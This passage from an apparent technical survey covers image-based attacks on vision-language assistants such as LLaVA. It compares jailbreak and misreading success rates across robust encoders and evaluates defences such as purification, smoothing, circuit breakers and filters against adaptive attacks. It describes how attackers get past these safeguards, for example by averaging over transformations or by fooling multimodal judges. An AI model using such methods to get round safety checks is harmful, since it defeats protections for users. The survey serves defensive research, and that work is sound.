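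Letting the encoder change during adversarial tuning did not help either. Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, this lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The robustness gained in pretraining is evidently easy to damage with much less training afterward.

### Transfer between ordinary and robust encoders

The attackers in all these tests had access to the defended model. An attacker who relies on transfer does worse, as long as the surrogate uses ordinary CLIP. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, adversarial images computed on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5 when both models used ordinary CLIP. The same images had no visible effect when LLaVA used either FARE encoder.

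Malik and colleagues tested every pairing of four encoders, each in its own copy of LLaVA. The figures are COCO caption scores at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Encoder in the surrogate | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE | Target: AdvXL-H | Target: AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
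| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

All the copies started from the same language model, but most attacks had little effect on a copy with a different encoder. This supports the earlier conclusion that misreading attacks depend mainly on the encoder. The table also shows the same asymmetry between FARE and ordinary CLIP that Mei and colleagues found with VEAttack.

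Malik and colleagues describe transfer between the two AdvXL encoders as strong, but the transferred attacks lower the scores by only about 14%. A robust surrogate therefore gave attackers only limited help against a robust target in these tests. It helped much more in Zhao and colleagues' classifier tests, though those attacks had twice the budget.

### Jailbreaks of LLaVA with a robust encoder

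None of this training involved harmful requests, but Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether their encoders also protect LLaVA-1.5 from image jailbreaks. They computed an adversarial image against each version of the model and counted the harmful replies to 40 harmful requests.

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
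| FARE, 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

Without an attack, LLaVA complies with about a third of the requests, whichever encoder it uses. Adversarial images at up to eight times the training budget more than double the harmful replies with ordinary CLIP but add almost none with the robust encoders. At 64/255, they add about ten with the robust encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since jailbreak attacks are still improving.

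Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts intended to draw out toxic text. The Detoxify classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 on attributes such as insult, obscenity and threat, and a reply counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. The figures give the number of toxic replies under white-box attack.

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
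| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L reduces toxic replies by about half or more at every budget. Adversarial tuning removes another 10 to 21, a difference about as large as chance alone could produce. Malik and colleagues don't report how many replies are toxic without an attack, so some of the remaining 200 or so toxic replies may not be caused by the image.

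The first row, for ordinary CLIP, is a reason for caution about the other rows. A budget of 64/255 allows every image that 16/255 allows, so a thorough attack would do at least as well with the larger budget. Instead, the attack on ordinary CLIP did worse with the larger budget, by 70 replies. The search evidently missed the most harmful images, and it may have missed them for the robust encoders too.

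### What the toxicity results say about stronger assistants

Producing toxic text is different from helping with a harmful request. Detoxify detects abusive language, so it would miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded and flag an obscene reply that is useless. LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, also often complies without any attack, as the 12 harmful replies above show. An image can make such a model more abusive without having to overcome strong refusals.

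A robust encoder should still help protect an assistant with strong safety tuning, because it limits how far invisible noise can move the language model's input regardless of that tuning. The benefit may be small, since Lin and colleagues' transferred images hardly ever jailbroke GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which leaves a better encoder little to prevent. It might help more against an attacker who has the weights of a well-tuned open model, but neither jailbreak experiment tested this case.

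Robustness to small perturbations also does not guarantee robustness to images made with no perturbation budget, such as UltraBreak's visible patterns. Protection extended well past the training budget of 4/255, but at 128/255 LLaVA gave more toxic replies with FARE than with ordinary CLIP. A budget of 128/255 is almost no limit, since an attacker who starts from a mid-grey image can produce any image. AdvXLCLIP-L stayed robust at this budget, though only against a search that was clearly incomplete.

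Images that contain a readable message are a clearer gap in the protection a robust encoder provides. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA on a published family of jailbreak images that contain writing. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that drew a harmful reply, was 36% with ordinary CLIP and 34% with the robust encoder from Schlarmann and colleagues. Such a small difference is to be expected, because the encoder is meant to represent the image accurately, and this attack works when it does.

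### Training the assistant to refuse under attack

Two groups have trained the later parts of the assistant against jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues' method, ProEAT, trains the projector to give similar outputs for clean and adversarial images, and trains the projector and language model together to avoid harmful replies. It lowered the success rate of the images with writing to 4%. On a second family of visible attack images, the success rate was 32% with ordinary CLIP, 25% with the robust encoder and 16% with ProEAT. Across five attacks and three open models, they report that ProEAT outperformed earlier defences by an average of 34% and reduced clean accuracy by about 1%.

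*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMLLM, which trains an assistant against a representation-space attack. Computing an adversarial image at every training step would be slow, so SafeMLLM instead searches for vectors that have a similar effect when placed around the text of a harmful request. It then updates the projector and language model to refuse despite those vectors, while also training on ordinary questions about pictures so that the assistant remains useful. SafeMLLM recomputes the vectors on the model it is defending, so it does not matter that such perturbations seldom transfer between models.

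Yin and colleagues tested six models with six kinds of jailbreak, including white-box attacks through images and text, and report that the defence worked against them without making ordinary answers worse. They also show that ordinary safety tuning is not enough, since a version of LLaVA tuned on examples of harmful pictures and questions resisted images containing writing but failed against computed perturbations of either the image or the text. A robust encoder has roughly the opposite strengths, so the two might complement each other.

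Both groups improved resistance to jailbreaks by training the projector and language model, whereas Malik and colleagues found that training these parts on top of ordinary CLIP made misreading worse. The results probably differ because the language model needs information that the encoder has lost to describe a corrupted picture correctly, but it can refuse a harmful request in plain text by reading the text alone and learning to give the picture less weight. If so, developers who want to protect against both jailbreaks and misreading will have to train the encoder as well as the language model.

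SafeMLLM's training also has no pixel budget, so its protection could in principle extend to any kind of image, provided that the vectors found in training are at least as harmful as those an image can produce. Yin and colleagues' evidence for this comes from two sizes each of three older open models (MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA), all of which refuse harmful requests less reliably than current commercial assistants.

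## Image preprocessing, purification and safeguards outside the vision encoder

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot retrain that model's vision encoder. Several cheaper defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged: altering the image before the encoder processes it, training the language model to resist harmful requests, and checking requests and replies with a separate classifier.

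### Resizing, compression and noise

An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise arrangement of small pixel changes. A defender can disrupt that arrangement by randomly resizing the image, adding random noise or saving it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. If T_r is such a transformation with random choices r, the assistant processes T_r(x′) instead of the attacker's image x′.

An attacker who expects the transformation can look for an image that works on average:

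$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_r \left[ J\left(T_r(x'),\, y\right) \right]$$

The attacker averages the gradient over several random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation. DI²-FGSM already does something very similar. Random resizing is probably a weak defence against the best transfer attacks, because their images are already made to work after resizing.

Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence for LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, a model that scores close to zero under their strongest attack. Adding noise to the attacked images raised LLaVA's scores to about the level of the versions with robust encoders, and its scores on clean images barely fell. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the noise. Malik and colleagues call this setting "black-box", although the term usually means the attacker lacks the weights. The comparison with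 the robust encoders favours the noise, because the attacks on those encoders were computed with full knowledge of the defended model.

They then gave the attacker more information by averaging the attack over noisy copies of the image, and most of the benefit of adding noise remained. However, they say this benefit does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who know less.

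Their measurements suggest that noise helps because the attack relies on a fragile point in feature space. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise also moved the features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. Similarly, a jailbreak image in the FORCE paper stopped working after a slight change. With the robust encoder, the similarity between attacked and clean features was about 0.95 at every noise level, so noise had little to correct.

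A defender cannot keep adding noise, because heavy noise also makes captions worse. In a separate test of ordinary image corruption, the most severe Gaussian noise lowered the caption score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP by 34% compared with the mildest. Changing the text prompt is very easy but also achieves little. Malik and colleagues tried warning the model that the image might be altered and putting random text before the question. An earlier study had found such changes helpful against a weaker attack, but under the stronger one they hardly improved the ordinary model's captions.

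These experiments concern misreading. Malik and colleagues' toxicity tests used robust encoders without added noise, so they do not show whether noise prevents jailbreaks.

### Why adaptive attacks decide the matter

A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it may fail once someone publishes or guesses it. Researchers therefore need to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A classifier defence from 2024 shows how much such testing can change the result.

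*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives a classifier several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, then combines separate predictions from several layers. For each class, it uses the third-highest rescaled score across the layers, so one or two misled layers cannot decide the answer. The idea is plausible, since Inkawhich and colleagues found that an output-level attack mostly disrupted a network's last layers.

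The initial evidence for the defence looked strong. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. Perturbations computed against it also tended to resemble the attacker's chosen class, as they do with genuinely robust classifiers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence suffered from gradient masking, where adversarial images exist nearby but the gradient does not lead the attacker to them. The random noise made the loss jump from one calculation to the next, and the combining rule further obscured the useful direction. As a check, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version within the budget. The original attack found one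 only 60% of the time.

They then strengthened the attack in stages. The table gives the defence's accuracy in per cent on 100 images from each collection, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Longer iterative attack | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6 | 22.2 |
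| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack, in which the researchers replaced the combining rule with a plain average, computed adversarial images on this simpler surrogate and tested them on the real defence. None of the techniques was new, and *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had already found that an older defence, which combined classifiers trained on transformed images, protected against adaptive attacks less well than expected.

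Adaptive tests can be wrong too. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a programming error in the first version of the re-evaluation let some perturbations reach 160/255, 20 times the limit. The table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

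### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in steps. A purifier uses the same ability to clean an uploaded image. It adds noise up to a chosen level t and then has the diffusion model remove it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, z, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{Denoise}(x_t)$$

Here z is random noise, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a_t is 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The diffusion model fills in a likely picture from what remains. More noise hides more of the attack, but also more of the small details, such as writing.

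DiffPure, the best-known purifier, removed most of SGHA-Attack's control over LLaVA's descriptions, but that test was not adaptive. Adaptive tests on classifiers have repeatedly lowered estimates of its robustness. DiffPure's inventors approximated the gradient through the many denoising steps because calculating it exactly needed too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) explains that later researchers found this approximation flawed, but their replacements either missed part of the gradient or used too few steps or random samples. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), one evaluation with full gradients found robustness of about 47%, and another found 17% after controlling for the purifier's randomness. An attacker cannot normally control that randomness, but the drop suggests that much of the protection comes from unpredictability rather than from reliably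 removing the perturbation.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, acting as a shopping agent. The agent saw a web page with five products and had to choose the one requested. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that left the product recognisable to people. The table shows the agent's percentage accuracy on 60 attacked pages and by how many percentage points each defence reduced its accuracy on clean pages.

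| Defence | Cost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Purifier with one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same purifier with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The adaptive attack removed most of the protection from compression and noise. Noise had remained effective against a similar averaging attack in Malik and colleagues' tests, but those limited perturbations to only 8/255. Purifiers resisted the adaptive attack much better, and the version with more noise kept most of its protection with only a small additional drawback. Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive results as upper limits on robustness because a better search might find images that theirs missed, which is a real possibility given DiffPure's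 history.

An attacker may not need to know a defence's exact settings. In tests on photographs containing text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the agent kept 66.9% accuracy with strong JPEG compression as the defence. Its accuracy fell to 57.1% when the researchers added an attack prepared for a wider range of compression levels.

Adjusting the purifier to each image did not help. A method that estimates from the image how much noise to add kept 56.7% accuracy on the attacked shopping pages, while a fixed noise level that lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. The estimate hardly changed when an attack was present, because a smooth, large-scale perturbation looks like ordinary picture content.

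The accuracy lost to purification and the time it takes depend on the task. Shrinking photographs to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered accuracy on questions about writing by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points, but the agent had to take a majority vote over 20 purified copies. At 1.4 seconds per copy, this takes about 28 seconds if done sequentially. A shopping page needed four copies at about one second each.

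Choosing the wrong product is closer to a misreading than to a jailbreak. Other researchers have applied diffusion purifiers to jailbreak images, but random defences are vulnerable there because a user can resubmit the same image until one try succeeds.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Adaptive tests can show that a defence fails, but they cannot prove that no attack will succeed. Randomised smoothing offers a proof for sufficiently small changes. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label:

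$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left[ f(x + z) = c \right], \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here f is an ordinary classifier, z is Gaussian noise and σ is the noise's standard deviation. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label, and suppose it is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for this method. In its simplest form, the label cannot change if the perturbation's L2 length is below

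$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof works because changing the image shifts all of its noisy copies together, and after a small shift their distribution still mostly overlaps the original one. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others. If p_A is 0.9, the image lies 1.28σ from that boundary, so the attacker must move it at least that far to change the majority label.

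Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This is small for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. A perturbation of length 0.64, spread evenly, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. An attack that can change each value by up to 8/255 can reach a length of about 12.2, or 19 times the certified radius. The proof covers only perturbations within that radius, so attacks at 16/255 can often defeat smoothed classifiers, as OPS did in the 2026 benchmark.

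The defender must also estimate p_A from a limited sample. If all of 100 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.60. When the lower estimate of p_A falls below one half, the method gives no certificate.

### From a label to a written answer

The certificate applies to votes among a fixed set of labels, but an assistant can phrase the same answer in many ways. "A dog on a beach" and "a dog running across sand" would count as different votes, so probably no single reply would win a majority. Even if one did, the certificate would guarantee only the reply's wording, not its truth or safety.

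Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, get around this by using another language model to judge the replies. For jailbreaks, it labels each reply harmful or harmless, which turns the problem back into classification. For other tasks, it can group replies that mean the same thing.

The judge can make mistakes. Let q be the share of replies it labels harmless and ε its error rate. The true share p is then

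$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

If q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least as large as q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that using q in place of p is safe. However, their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. A judge that never flags a harmless reply but misses 30% of harmful ones would label 90% of replies harmless (q) when only 86% are (p). With σ at 0.5, the radius should then be 0.53 instead of 0.64.

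The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-1.6 with an image and a set of harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study. The average certified radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. Checking 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, and checking 1,000 took 38 seconds. One of the four requests they show in detail received no certificate because most of the replies were harmful.

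The guarantee is less useful against jailbreaks than against misreading, where a defender may want to protect a particular photograph from small changes. A user attempting a jailbreak can upload any picture, including one far outside the certified radius of every ordinary photograph. The method also depends on an accurate judge of harmful replies. A developer who has one could use it to block harmful replies directly, without generating 100 replies.

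### Safeguards in and around the language model

The robust encoders left LLaVA vulnerable to images that contain readable instructions, and purifiers probably do too, since a good purifier keeps text legible. Safeguards on the language side can act directly on the harmful request or reply.

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 for this purpose. They fine-tune a model so that its internal states during harmful replies no longer resemble the original model's, while its states during ordinary replies stay the same. If h₀ gives the original states and h the new ones, the training objective is roughly

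$$\min_h \; \alpha \max\left(0,\; \cos(h(s), h_0(s))\right) + \beta \left\lVert h(r) - h_0(r) \right\rVert_2$$

Here s is a harmful example, r is an ordinary one, and α and β set the balance between the two aims. When the model starts to produce harmful text, its internal states move away from those that would continue that text, and the reply usually becomes incoherent. The training does not depend on how the attacker provoked the reply, so it might also stop image attacks.

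In the inventors' tests, circuit breakers greatly reduced harmful replies from a version of LLaVA under white-box image attacks. Later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler re-evaluated circuit breakers on text-only models. Their better-tuned version of an attack that adds continuous vectors to the prompt succeeded on every request they tested. This result makes the original image tests less reassuring, but it does not show that images can defeat circuit breakers, because the attack could use any vectors, while an image can produce only those that the encoder and projector allow.

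Latent adversarial training also works on internal states. At each step, the trainer searches for a change to the model's activations that makes it comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The method's best-known jailbreak tests used text-only models. SafeMLLM applies a similar idea to multimodal assistants, so its results are better evidence about image jailbreaks.

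Input and output classifiers leave the assistant's weights unchanged. In a jailbreak like FORCE's, the harmful request is in the text, so a filter can check it without processing the image, and the perturbation cannot affect the filter directly. The attacker would have to disguise the request or reply as well. When the text is harmless and the image contains the harmful part, a text-only input filter may miss the request, but an output filter can still detect the reply.

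A filter that also processes images has its own vision encoder, which can be attacked too. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that adversarial images can make multimodal judges rate unsafe pictures as safer than they are. Filters also block some harmless requests and do little to prevent the assistant from misreading an image.

### How the defences compare

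The table includes robust encoders for comparison.

| Defence | What it stops | Cost | Tested adaptively? | Tested on image jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Misreading attacks by unaware attackers | Little at low levels | Yes. Held up at 8/255 but mostly failed at 64/255 | Not in these studies |
| JPEG compression | Some misreading attacks by unaware attackers | About 3 points on shopping pages | Yes. Mostly failed | Not in these studies |
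| Diffusion purification | Most attacks on the shopping agent | 3 to 5 points on shopping pages, more on small writing, and extra time | Yes. Partly held up | Yes, in other work |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change within a small certified radius | Dozens to thousands of replies per request | Not needed within the radius | Yes, but it certifies only a harmful-or-harmless label |
| Robust encoder | Many misreading attacks and some invisible jailbreaks | Retraining and lower clean scores | Yes. Partly held up | Yes, on LLaVA-1.5 |
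| Circuit breakers | Many harmful replies | Fine-tuning the language model | Yes. Failed against unrestricted vectors on text-only models | Yes |
| Latent adversarial training and SafeMLLM | Many harmful replies | Fine-tuning, with a search at each step | Yes, with white-box attacks | Yes, for SafeMLLM on older open models |
| Input and output classifiers | Harmful requests and replies they recognise | Extra computation and some wrongly blocked requests | Partly. Adversarial images misled judges that process pictures | Only as part of whole commercial services |
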